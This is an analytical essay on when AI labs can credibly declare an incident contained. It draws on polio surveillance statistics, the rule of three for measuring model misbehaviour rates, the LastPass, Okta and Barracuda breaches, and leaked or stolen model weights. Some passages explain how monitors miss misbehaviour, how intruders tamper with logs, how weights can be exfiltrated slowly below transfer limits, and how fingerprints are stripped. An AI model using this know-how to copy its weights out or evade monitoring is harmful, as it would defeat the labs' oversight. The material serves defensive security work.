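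The researchers regard this as a validation of the method, because the virus was still present in the first period and gone by the end of the second. The validation is weak, since an 85 per cent probability of freedom is compatible with either outcome and two periods are too few to check a probability. The result also depends on the design prevalence. When the researchers assumed one infection per 10,000 children instead of one per 100,000, the model already gave a high probability by mid-2015 that the virus had gone. It had not, which was one of their reasons for preferring the stricter figure. It still seems safe to conclude that nearly two years without a case fell well short of 95 per cent confidence, even on figures that probably overstated how well anyone could detect infections in Borno.

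### Three assumptions

The simple formula treats the weeks as independent, the sensitivity as constant and the problem as unable to return from outside.

Weekly checks are not independent if the same cause makes them all miss. If a monitor cannot recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour, running it for 12 weeks is no better than running it for one. Adding a second monitor with the same weakness does not help either. In Nigeria, the conflict could disrupt both paralysis reporting and wastewater sampling, and Nightingale and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their estimate of combined sensitivity too high.

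Changes in sensitivity are easier to handle. The analyst replaces (1 − *S*)ⁿ with the product of each week's chance of a miss. Nigeria added many wastewater sites after 2016, which raised sensitivity. If the analysis had ignored this improvement, the model would have reached 95 per cent confidence five months later. At an AI lab, sensitivity may well fall instead, if the investigators return to their normal work after the first fortnight. Later clean weeks would then count for less than earlier ones.

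The chance that the virus will be reintroduced limits how confident anyone can be that a country is free of polio. Nightingale and colleagues assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance each month that someone would bring the virus into Nigeria. At a sensitivity of 9 per cent, a new introduction would typically go unnoticed for most of a year, so the probability of freedom can never rise much above 99 per cent, however long searches find nothing. In November 2021 Malawi reported a case of wild polio that investigators traced to Pakistan, and further cases followed in Mozambique, according to *Polio eradication in Africa*. The 2020 certificate remained correct because it covered only indigenous wild virus, but that also meant it gave no assurance against vaccine-derived strains. Nigeria's Taraba State was still fighting those strains in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

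### An area that is never searched

A search can have a good chance of finding a problem in the places it examines (good detection) but examine few places (poor coverage). In Nigerian districts and months where wastewater sampling sites covered more than a tenth of the population, Nightingale and colleagues estimated an average sensitivity of 96 per cent. The average across all districts and months was 2.6 per cent because most districts had few sites or none, so better laboratories would hardly have raised it.

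Multiplying coverage by detection to get *S* for the formula works if the search covers a new random selection of places each week, because every place eventually gets searched, but it fails badly if the search leaves out the same places every time.

Suppose a lab is looking for an intruder. It has logs from 90 per cent of its machines, and a weekly scan of those logs detects an intruder 80 per cent of the time. The other machines keep no logs. Multiplying gives a weekly sensitivity of 72 per cent, and after four clean weeks the formula puts the chance that the intruder is still there at 0.6 per cent. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that a remaining intruder is only on the machines without logs, the four scans have done nothing to reduce that possibility. Let *u* stand for that one-in-ten chance. The term (1 − *S*)ⁿ then becomes

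*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *S*)ⁿ

where *S* is now the sensitivity on the machines with logs. With *u* at 0.1 and *p* at 0.5, the chance that the intruder is still there after four weeks is 9.2 per cent, about 15 times the first answer. After four years it would be 9.1 per cent. However large *n* becomes, the result cannot fall below *pu*/(*pu* + 1 − *p*).

Improving the scan from 80 to 99 per cent would not help either, because almost all the remaining risk is on the unlogged machines. Even a weak search of them would help a great deal. If the lab could check them each week with a sensitivity of only 20 per cent, the chance that the intruder remained would fall to 4 per cent after four clean weeks and below 1 per cent after 12. Borno's informants helped in a similar way, as a few people with phones in closed villages could add more to the search than another wastewater site in a well-covered city.

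For Nigeria in 2015, *u* was much larger than a tenth. If half the chance of surviving virus lay in places that polio workers could not enter and nobody left, an initial risk of 50 per cent could never have fallen below a third, however long the wait. A 2015 model by Famulare, described by Nightingale and colleagues, put the probability that the virus had gone at 84 per cent. It also gave a better than 99 per cent chance that surveillance would find a case by the end of that year if the virus had survived. The virus had survived, and the first detected cases were in children who fell ill in July 2016. Famulare had allowed for imperfect surveillance by halving the assumed ratio of cases to infections. This uniform discount makes detection slower everywhere, but it cannot represent a district where detection is impossible.

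In its international code for animal diseases, the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) requires anyone who searches only part of a population to justify their conclusions about the rest, based on how the disease behaves and how representative the searched part is. The belief that Borno's trapped populations were too small to sustain polio was such a justification, but nobody had the population figures to support it. An AI lab that says an intruder could not have reached its unlogged machines makes the same sort of claim, and needs evidence about how its network is connected.

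### The rule of three

The calculations so far concern something that is either present or absent, but a misaligned behaviour is often better described by a rate, such as one failure in every thousand tasks. After a test with no failures, a lab can use a different rule to estimate how high that rate could be. If the behaviour occurs at rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a lab runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about one in 1,000. At a higher rate, a test of this size would show no failures less than one time in 20.

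*Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug companies use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule is reliable for samples larger than about 30. It assumes that the people running the trial would have noticed a side effect, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked before accepting a count of zero.

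If the detector catches only a share *S* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*nS*). If it catches 60 per cent, the 3,000 clean trials rule out only rates above one in 600. A lab that searches its transcripts, as Anthropic did in 2026, can estimate *S* by mixing in transcripts with known misbehaviour and counting how many its reviewers find. These planted cases serve the same purpose as the children paralysed by other illnesses, and have the same weakness. They measure detection only where the lab plants them, and only for kinds of misbehaviour it already knows how to imitate.

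The trials also have to be independent. If the lab runs each of 100 tasks 30 times, and the model nearly always does the same thing when it repeats a task, the 3,000 trials provide little more information than 100 would. The bound is then closer to 3 per cent than to one in 1,000. It also holds only for tasks like those in the test, so thousands of clean runs on short coding problems are weak evidence about a model that works for days with internet access.

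Even a valid upper bound on the failure rate may allow many failures once the model is back in use. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would fail 100 times a day if it performed 100,000 tasks daily, and the 3,000 clean trials could not rule that out. To show that the model would probably fail less than once a day, the lab would need about 300,000 clean trials with a perfect detector, or about 500,000 with one that catches 60 per cent of failures.

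## LastPass, Okta and Barracuda: breaches declared over too early

An intruder in a computer network, unlike the poliovirus in Nigeria, can erase records and switch methods when the company starts to respond. In 2022 and 2023, the security companies LastPass, Okta and Barracuda each told customers how they had dealt with a breach, then had to tell them that it was larger or had lasted longer than they had thought. LastPass corrected itself after 76 days, Okta after 26 and Barracuda after 16. The companies' notices and later accounts by regulators and investigators show much of what each company could have known when it first spoke.

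### LastPass: a stolen key that stayed in use

LastPass is a password manager that stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault, which only that customer's master password can open. *12-22-2022* (Toubba, 2022) collects the company's notices from 2022. On August 25 the chief executive, Karim Toubba, told customers that someone had used a developer's account to steal source code. The investigation was still running, he wrote, but "we have achieved a state of containment". On September 15 he announced that LastPass and the security firm Mandiant had finished the investigation. He said the intruder had been active for four days in August, and that LastPass had no evidence of activity outside those days or of access to customers' data.

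On November 30 Toubba reported that someone had used information from the August theft to reach customers' data, and on December 22 he reported that the intruder had copied a backup of customers' vaults. The following March, LastPass (2023) wrote of the August theft, "We declared this incident closed", and explained that it had led to the second theft.

The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, later reconstructed what had been happening in the meantime. The OIPC, the privacy regulator in the Canadian province of Alberta, recorded which backups went missing.

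| 2022 | LastPass | The intruder |
|---|---|---|
| August 11–13 | Receives an alert, opens an investigation and hires Mandiant | Takes over a second employee's home computer on August 12 |
| August 16–18 | Changes the access keys to its cloud storage | |
| August 20 | | Exports the contents of that employee's work vault |
| August 25 | Announces containment | Holds everything needed to copy the backups |
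| September 15 | Announces that the investigation is complete | Is partway through copying the backups |
| October 15 | Receives an alert about its cloud storage | Attempts unusual actions there |
| October 26 | | Last known activity |
| November 2 | Security team learns of the October alert | |
| November 30 | Discloses the second intrusion | |
| December 22 | Discloses the theft of vault backups | |

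The ICO had no proof that the same person or group carried out both intrusions, although The CyberWire reported that LastPass described an intruder who had "pivoted from the first incident".

To copy the backups, the intruder needed an access key to the cloud storage and the key that LastPass had used to encrypt the backups. The stolen source code contained the backup key only in encrypted form, so the intruder also needed a decryption key, which four senior engineers had in their work vaults. LastPass kept the decryption key elsewhere, so it believed the backup key was safe. It replaced the storage access keys and the unencrypted passwords and keys in the source code, but it kept using the same backup key.

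By then the intruder had already broken into the home computer of one of the four engineers through an outdated version of Plex, a media-streaming program, and installed software that recorded what the engineer typed, including the master password. LastPass let staff open their work vaults on personal computers, so that password and a stolen cookie, which made the intruder's device look trusted, were enough to get in. Changing the storage access keys did not help, presumably because the vault the intruder emptied on August 20 contained the new ones.

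On September 15, the activity had not stopped, it extended well beyond the developers' systems, and a stolen key still worked. LastPass had reasons for doubt at the time. Toubba acknowledged in the September notice that the investigators did not know how the intruder had got into the developer's laptop. According to the ICO, they also could not establish the full extent of the first intrusion, because the intruder had covered their tracks and a scheduled system upgrade had coincided with it. The investigators found no trace of activity outside four days in August, but this was therefore weak evidence that there had been none.

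The simplest safeguard would have been for LastPass to assume that the intruder could use every secret in the stolen code, encrypted or not, and to replace them all. The intruder copied five pieces of the customer database, four of which dated from August 30 or later. If LastPass had started encrypting its backups with a new key by August 25, the old key would probably have been useless for those four. Stolen keys were also reused inside OpenAI in July 2026.

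LastPass could also have tested its reason for keeping the old key, by asking the four engineers whether they recognised every recent login to their vaults. It later found that an outsider had opened one engineer's vault on August 19, 20 and 22, all before the first announcement.

An automatic alarm did go off on October 15, but the security staff who received it could not tell whether the activity was legitimate. They emailed a list of people responsible for the cloud storage, which contained one LastPass engineer and a team from GoTo, a sister company. Nobody was sure who should investigate. LastPass's security team heard about the alarm 18 days after it went off, a week after the intruder's last known activity.

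Three months after the copying ended, customers learned that someone had their vaults. Anyone with a copy can keep guessing master passwords indefinitely, so customers with weak master passwords needed to change every password they had stored. The intruder took the vault data of about 1.2 million people in Britain alone. The ICO found no evidence that anyone had read the encrypted contents, and fined LastPass £1.2 million for its security failings, not for declaring the incident over.

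### Okta: 134 customers, then nearly all of them

Okta runs login systems for other companies. In late September 2023 someone got into its support system, where customers upload files when they need help. Some of these files are recordings of browser activity and can contain session tokens, which keep a user logged in. Anyone with a valid token can act as that user.

David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, disclosed the breach on October 20 in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023). He wrote that Okta had notified every affected customer, and that for anyone it had not contacted there was "no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets". Two weeks later, in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023), he wrote that the investigation was finalised and that the intruder had reached files belonging to 134 customers, less than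 1 per cent of the total.

On November 29 Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. Okta's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing for investors, contains this correction and the company's customer count of over 18,800. The reported share of customers affected rose from about 0.7 per cent to nearly all. The main exceptions were customers in two high-security environments for US government work, which had their own support system.

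Okta's staff had already misread the logs once before the error that led to the low count. When 1Password, a customer, reported suspicious activity on September 29, they suspected that 1Password had fallen for malware or phishing. They searched the support system's logs for the entry that appears when someone opens a file from within a support case. The intruder had instead used a separate Files tab, which generates a different entry, so the staff missed the downloads for 14 days. On October 13 another customer, BeyondTrust, gave them an IP address that the intruder had used. They searched the logs for it, found the hijacked account on October 16 and disabled it the next day.

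Okta got the figure of 134 by listing the support files the intruder had opened and counting the customers they belonged to. But on September 28, the first day of the intrusion, the intruder had also run a report on the support system's users. Okta's staff reran the report from its standard template to find out what it contained. The template applied filters that the intruder had removed, so their list was much shorter than the intruder's.

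Okta's security records showed that the file the intruder downloaded was larger than the one the staff had produced. The staff noticed the mismatch only when they rechecked their work after November 3. Comparing the two sizes before publishing the count would have exposed the error. An AI lab that reconstructs an agent's actions from its transcripts can run a similar check, for example by comparing the amount of data in the transcripts with the amount its network equipment recorded.

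Only Okta's claim about scope is known to have been wrong. Okta had shut the intruder out, although Cloudflare, one of the five customers the intruder then targeted, said the access lasted until at least October 18, a day or more after the date Okta gave. The low count was also less misleading about the most serious harm, the theft of session tokens. For 99.6 per cent of the people in the report, the only contact details were a name and an email address, which are mainly useful for phishing. Still, many of them were administrators, and a warning in October could have helped the 6 per cent of Okta's customers, roughly 1,100 companies, that did not require their administrators to use a second login step.

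Okta could tell 134 customers that they were affected once it had identified them, but it needed a complete account of what the intruder had done before it could tell the other 18,700 that they were not. Its staff had good reason to doubt that they had one. They had spent two weeks looking for the wrong log entry. On October 18 they noticed that the logs lacked the intruder's final hours, and on October 19 they found more stolen files. Okta sent the notice reassuring the other customers on October 20.

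### Barracuda: patched devices with intruders inside

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is a device that scans an organisation's incoming email. In October 2022, hackers whom Mandiant suspects of spying for China began sending emails with archive files attached. When a gateway scanned one of these archives, a flaw caused it to run commands that the hackers had hidden in the name of a file inside. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes the campaign, based on Mandiant's investigation for Barracuda.

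Barracuda discovered the attacks on May 19, 2023, and sent a patch to its gateways the next day. On May 21 it sent affected devices a script "to contain the incident and counter unauthorized access methods", according to a company statement quoted in Vumetric's *Replace Barracuda ESG appliances, company urges* (2023). On June 6 it told affected customers to replace their gateways, regardless of which patches they had received. Barracuda's statement gave only the script's aim, so this is the least clear of the three cases of declaring a breach over. Larsen and colleagues also write that the June notice repeated earlier advice, so some customers may have known sooner. But a customer whose gateway had received both the patch and the script could easily have concluded that the intruders were gone.

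The patch corrected how the gateway handled file names, which closed the route the hackers had used to get in. But they had already used the flaw to run a first command, then installed their own programs and altered some of Barracuda's software. The patch left all of this in place, so hackers who were already inside no longer needed the original route. On some gateways, a scheduled job contacted the hackers' server every hour and every day, so the connection started from inside. A program called Seaspy watched incoming mail traffic and opened a connection when it received a particular signal. The altered Barracuda software carried out instructions hidden in ordinary-looking emails.

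The May 21 script was supposed to counter these programs, but it only worked against what Barracuda knew about. The hackers began to modify their programs within a day, and from May 22 to May 24 they were active on victims' gateways in at least 16 countries. SecurityWeek reports a second surge in early June, which Mandiant described as the most intense activity of the campaign. According to TechTarget, the hackers had new backdoors ready in case someone discovered them, and put them on the gateways of a few high-priority targets.

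Mandiant estimated that roughly 5 per cent of the gateways were compromised. The other 95 per cent were very probably safe once patched. The patch therefore justified an all-clear for most customers but not for the rest, and Barracuda had to know which customers were in each group.

By May 23 Barracuda knew that the hackers had been breaking in since October. They had had more than seven months to prepare for discovery, which was a good reason to distrust every gateway they had entered. A good check would have been to record, from elsewhere on the network, which internet addresses each gateway contacted in the days after the script ran. Contact with an unfamiliar server would have shown that the script had failed. This would have been more reliable than inspecting the gateways from within, because one of the hackers' tools hid programs from the gateway's own list of what was running.

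Barracuda's choice of which gateways to check would also have mattered. One of the new backdoors, Depthcharge, appeared from May 30 and was on about 2.6 per cent of the compromised gateways, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is about one in 770 of all gateways in use. A random sample of 100 from all gateways would have had about a 12 per cent chance of including one with Depthcharge, compared with 93 per cent for a random sample of 100 compromised gateways. Either sample would have missed it in the first week, before it appeared.

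The security company Rapid7 (2023) inferred from the instruction to replace the hardware that the malware might survive even a complete wipe of the device. Replacement makes sense without that assumption too, since it removes malware that nobody has found. But it does nothing about an intruder who has moved from the gateway into the customer's own network, which only the customer can check. TechTarget dates the first sign of such movement to May 16, four days before the patch. The hackers had also stolen security certificates that customers kept on their gateways. *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, therefore urged affected customers to search for signs of malicious activity as well as follow Barracuda's instructions.

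### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations from 2025. The median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases it was 122 days, according to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*. Mandiant (2026) links the overall rise to intruders who settle in devices at the edge of a network, such as email gateways, which often lack standard monitoring.

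Okta took 18 days to find the hijacked account. LastPass's second intruder was active for 64 days before the October alert and 82 days before the security team heard of it. The first attacks on Barracuda's gateways came 221 days before they were discovered.

Waiting 14 days after closing a breach is not enough to establish that it is over. That was the median time to detection in Mandiant's cases, so half of the intruders went undetected for longer, and half of the spies went undetected for more than four months. The figures also leave out intruders whom nobody has found yet. However, many of these victims did not know that they had anything to look for. A lab that has just suffered a breach should be searching harder, so it may find a remaining intruder sooner than the medians suggest. How much sooner depends on its surveillance sensitivity, which cannot be estimated from other companies'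 dwell times.

Victims detected the breach themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases and learned of it from outsiders in 34 per cent, according to a summary by Fixed Intel. Okta first heard of its breach from customers. A company that relies only on its own monitoring for an all-clear ignores the source that uncovered about a third of these breaches. Asking customers and partners takes little effort, and it works better if they know what to look for. Okta's October 20 notice included a list of internet addresses to look for, but in the same notice Okta told customers that they were unaffected if it had not contacted them, which gave those customers little reason to search.

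Mandiant also reports that intruders got in through a "prior compromise" in 10 per cent of its cases. longform.social explains that this means one intruder took over access from another, for example when a ransomware gang gets it from a specialist in break-ins. This can happen to a company that never noticed the first breach, so the figure does not measure how often companies declare breaches over too early.

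Handovers from one intruder to another make an all-clear harder to justify. The median time between a break-in and a handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. By the time a company has removed the intruder it knows about, another may have been using the same way in for days, with different tools and addresses. A search for traces of the first intruder could easily miss the second.

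### Why the known failures do not give a failure rate

The LastPass, Okta and Barracuda breaches are well known because the companies' statements about them turned out to be wrong or incomplete. Few people write about a correct all-clear, because nothing further happens. For example, Okta had the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg independently investigate the 2023 breach. The firm found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had already reported, and Okta closed the case. That all-clear is not known to have failed, and it gets much less attention than Okta's earlier figure of 134 customers.

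This makes it impossible to estimate from such cases how often all-clears fail. Suppose companies issue 1,000 all-clears in one year and 20 of them fail publicly. The next year they issue only 100, and 20 of those fail publicly. The failure rate has risen from 2 to 20 per cent, but anyone who collects failures from the news will find 20 cases in both years.

Companies that keep looking are also more likely to find their failures. Okta found its error because its staff re-examined an investigation they had already called final. If they had stopped on November 3, the count of 134 might still stand, and Okta's statement would look like a success. Counting corrections can therefore make a careful company look worse than a careless one. It could also discourage companies from looking again if customers and investors punish every correction.

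A better estimate would start from a list of all-clears chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. Researchers could take every breach notice filed with a regulator in a given year, record what each company claimed about scope and containment, and follow each case for two years. They would still miss failures that nobody discovered, so the estimate would be a minimum.

Without such a list, a lab cannot take *p*, the starting probability that a problem persists, from the best-known failures, because they would push it far too high. The failures can still help a lab choose its checks, since a single case is enough to show that a particular mistake is possible. The LastPass breach shows why a lab should replace stolen keys even if they are encrypted, and that advice is sound regardless of how often all-clears fail.

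## Leaked model weights: what can still be contained once a copy exists

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers in institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, approving applicants case by case under a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, records that users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face and that Meta filed takedown requests.

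The 4chan link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central copy that Meta could ask a website to delete. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon carried the model, and that someone had asked on Meta's GitHub page for a torrent link to be added. A Meta spokesperson responded that the company aims to share such models with researchers who can help evaluate them.

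LastPass could have made its stolen backup key useless by replacing it. Meta could not disable the leaked LLaMA weights in a similar way, because a copy works without Meta's servers. The four versions of LLaMA had between 7 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, all four together took up about 236 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable disk.

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and some users suspected that the French company Mistral had leaked it deliberately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Quantising a model stores its numbers less precisely, which makes the file smaller but usually reduces quality somewhat. Even so, The Decoder's *Unintentional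 AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu outperformed Mistral Medium in some tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it.

Mistral knew which customer its leak had come from, so it could stop giving that customer new models, but this did not affect the copies already in circulation. After a public leak, a lab can truthfully say which files leaked and that it has closed the route through which they leaked, but never that it knows who has the model or that people have stopped using it.

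The danger from a leaked model can still decline. Once anyone can freely download a model that does everything the leaked one does, the leaked copy gives a criminal little extra help. A lab could reasonably announce that this had happened, but that would be a claim about other companies' models, and the leak would be no more contained than before.

### Possible access, a known holder, a public copy

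A lab that suspects a leak may not know whether anyone took a copy, or it may know exactly who has one. The four claims have to cover the lab's own systems and any copies outside them.

| Claim | Weights possibly accessed | Weights copied to a known party | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity has stopped | Available if the lab has cut off access and its records show no transfer | Available for copying from the lab; for use of the copy, only if the lab can verify what the holder does | Never available for the copies |
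| The lab knows the scope | Available if reliable records cover the whole period | Available for the files taken; further copies are hard to rule out | Available for the files taken, never for who has them |
| The lab has removed the cause | Available once the lab has closed the exit route | Same | Same |
| Recurrence is unlikely | Available if the lab can show that no copy left | Depends on the holder's motives and security | Available only for thefts of other models |

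Weights held by a known party can become public in minutes. Mistral's customer had permission to hold its copy, but one of the customer's employees posted it. A lab that gives an all-clear after recovering its weights from a known party should therefore name a reopening trigger, which is an observation that would lead the lab to withdraw the all-clear. The obvious trigger is the model appearing anywhere outside the lab.

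The lab may also ask the holder to confirm in writing that they have deleted the files. That gives it grounds to sue if the confirmation proves false, and an honest company with a reputation to protect will probably comply. But deleting a file from one disk doesn't show whether the holder had already copied it to another, so written confirmation from someone who stole the weights gives little assurance.

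### Evidence that the weights stayed inside

A lab is in the best position if it can show that nobody took a copy of the weights. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so the evidence has to come from records of data transfers and from limits on which transfers were possible.

Large models are slow to steal over a restricted connection. Sending a one-terabyte model takes about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second, but less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second. The table also shows a copy quantised to a quarter of the size, since Miqu was useful in quantised form.

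| Outbound speed | One terabyte | Quantised to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MB/s | 116 days | 29 days |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes |

A lab can use a transfer limit to prove that a complete theft was impossible. If an intruder had access for four hours and the machines holding the weights could send out no more than 1 megabyte per second in total, at most 14.4 gigabytes left, or 1.4 per cent of a 1-terabyte model. The lab does not need to find evidence of the theft in its logs, but it does need to know how long the intruder had access. The limit must also apply to all connections combined. If each connection had its own limit of 1 megabyte per second, an intruder could open 50 and copy the whole model in less than six hours.

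A patient intruder can stay below a limit on outbound traffic. Over 122 days, the median time before detection in Mandiant's espionage cases, an intruder could send out a terabyte at 95 kilobytes per second. For slow thefts the lab needs outbound traffic records, which list how much data each machine sent, when and to which address. These records are useful even if the thief encrypted the data, because encryption doesn't hide the volume. The lab has to check individual machines and destinations, because a theft can be too small to notice in the total. If its data centres send out 500 terabytes on a normal day, a stolen terabyte adds only 0.2 per cent.

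Access logs show which accounts opened the weight files. They work well against an outsider using an account that has no reason to open those files. They are weaker against an employee who opens them every week for legitimate work, because a theft may produce the same log entry as an ordinary test. They can also miss an intruder on a machine that is already running the model, since the intruder can copy the weights from the machine's memory without opening the files.

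Network records would not show someone copying the weights to a portable disk and carrying it out. A pocket-sized disk can hold a terabyte, so a lab also needs to stop staff from attaching storage to the machines that hold the weights, or log every time they do. If police seize a suspect's devices, an examiner can look for the files and for signs that someone copied them elsewhere. Even if the examiner finds no weights on those devices, copies may exist elsewhere, and encryption may prevent the examiner from ruling out a copy on the devices themselves.

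### Logs that end too soon or that an intruder can edit

Many companies delete logs after a fixed period to save money. Suppose a lab keeps traffic records for 90 days and discovers an intruder who entered 122 days ago. It has no records of the intruder's first 32 days, and copying the weights out at 1 megabyte per second would have taken fewer than 12 days. The lab could search the remaining records perfectly and still not know whether the intruder had taken the weights.

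The lab therefore has to keep logs for well over the median dwell time, since Barracuda's intruders went undetected for 221 days. It also has to switch off automatic deletion as soon as it suspects a breach, or it will lose the oldest records during the investigation. Traffic records are tiny compared with the traffic itself, so a company that trains large models should be able to afford to keep them for two years.

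Clean records are weaker evidence against a theft if the intruder could have altered them. Suppose a lab initially puts the chance that an intruder took the weights at 20 per cent, and a transfer would leave a trace in its records 95 per cent of the time. If the records show no trace and the intruder could not have altered them, the chance of a theft falls to about 1 per cent. If the intruder could have altered them, and would have removed the trace half the time, the chance falls only to about 12 per cent.

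A lab can protect its records by sending them immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but lets no one change old ones. The main network's administrators should not have accounts on that system, since intruders often gain administrator privileges. Records from two independent places are better still, because a mismatch between them, like the one between Okta's file sizes, would show that something is missing.

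### Watching for a stolen model

If a lab cannot rule out a theft, it can look for the stolen model. The simplest method is to search model-sharing sites, torrents and criminal markets for files identical to its own. But quantising or slightly retraining a model changes the files, so an exact comparison would miss a copy like Miqu.

Fingerprints are features that identify a model even after such changes. Some are patterns in the weights, which an owner can compare only after obtaining the suspect's files. Others are secret pairs of questions and answers that the owner trains into the model before releasing it. To test a suspicious chatbot, the owner asks it several of the secret questions. If it gives the same strange answers, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, the owner can also tell which customer a leaked copy came from.

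Secret questions have to survive further training, since a thief would probably adapt the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without harming its general performance, and found that fingerprints persisted through ordinary further training. The large number matters because each test reveals a question to whoever runs the suspect model, who can then block it.

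Fingerprints are much less certain to survive when the thief is trying to remove them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes against someone who runs a stolen model and wants to hide its origin. The attacks completely bypassed all ten and left the model useful. The absence of a match is therefore only weak evidence that a model isn't stolen, although a match is good evidence that it is. A fingerprint is most likely to catch a careless thief, or a customer who doesn't know the model is stolen.

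All these methods fail if the thief never offers the model to anyone else. A lab cannot query a model that runs on a private network, and the files will not appear on a public host or market. Intelligence services and competitors have good reasons to keep a stolen model private, because publishing it would reveal the theft and give their rivals the same advantage. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a theft at 10 per cent and thinks four thieves in five would keep the model private. If it searches every public source perfectly and finds nothing, its estimate should fall only to about 8 per cent, however long the search goes on. For the same reason, a year without a publicly confirmed theft of a leading lab's weights would be only weak evidence that none had occurred.

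The remaining precautions are inside the lab, which can reduce the number of people and machines that can read the weights, or lock the weights down entirely for a time, as OpenAI did with a research model in 2026. These steps can make a second theft harder, but they don't contain the copy that already exists.

### Claude Mythos Preview: access without the weights

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. A few users in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that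 hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training services company.

The article reports that intruders used the model, not that they obtained its weights, although its headline calls the incident a leak of the model. Someone who sends questions to a model on another company's servers gets only its answers. The provider can end that access and, if it keeps complete logs, list everything the intruders asked, but it can do neither for a stolen copy of the weights.

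Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems. It was right not to declare the incident contained, since the group involved reportedly still had access. The group reportedly said it had not used the model for cyberattacks, but its members had good reason to play down what they had done. Anthropic's statement did not mention the weights. To rule out their theft, the company would have had to establish whether the vendor's systems held a copy or only passed questions on to Anthropic.

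David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China had already done so. The break-in shows that access was easier than Anthropic intended, which makes other break-ins more likely, but it is not evidence that any particular country got in. Lindner also estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That estimate is more useful because it shows how many accounts Anthropic would have to check before it could claim to know the scope of the breach.

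### Cathedral: a promise to delete

Cathedral, a security startup, announced on October 26, 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours through third-party software. It said the agents had reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems but said the intruders never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

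That was a firmer claim than "we found no evidence", and it may well be correct. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into its own software before turning to the outside products, which suggests that the better-protected systems had held. But in the press accounts, the only support for the claim about the weights is Anthropic's own statement. The company could have supported it by describing how it separates its business systems from the machines that hold weights, or by disclosing records of outbound traffic from those machines for the days in question.

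How much data an intruder could have copied depends on the transfer speed as well as the length of the intrusion. Korean journalists 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고* report that Cathedral got in on October 8 and that Anthropic noticed on October 10 and cut off access the same day. In two days, a connection running at 100 megabytes per second can carry 17 terabytes, but one running at 1 megabyte per second can carry only 173 gigabytes. A strict transfer limit would therefore have been strong evidence against the theft of a terabyte-sized model.

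Anthropic knew that Cathedral held the business data, and it obtained written confirmation that Cathedral had deleted what it took and would not use it. The data included names, email addresses and account details for about 100 Korean business accounts. Anthropic reported the exposure to South Korea's privacy regulator on October 31 and told business customers in Korea and elsewhere on November 7. Cathedral was a participant in Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers, and as a security company it would lose a great deal if it were caught lying about the deletion. But Anthropic accused Cathedral of not disclosing all of its testing. If that is true, Anthropic was relying on a promise from a company that had already given it an incomplete account.

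*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as having "no evidence that anyone exploited these vulnerabilities outside of Cathedral". That statement depends on how well Anthropic's monitoring detects intruders, which the Cathedral intrusion tested unintentionally. A spokesperson said the monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it. The monitoring caught part of the activity, and it took two days. An intruder who moved more slowly than Cathedral's agents, or who had used the same flaws months earlier, might have gone undetected. Anthropic could strengthen its statement by saying how far back it had searched and whether the search would have found all of Cathedral's activity.

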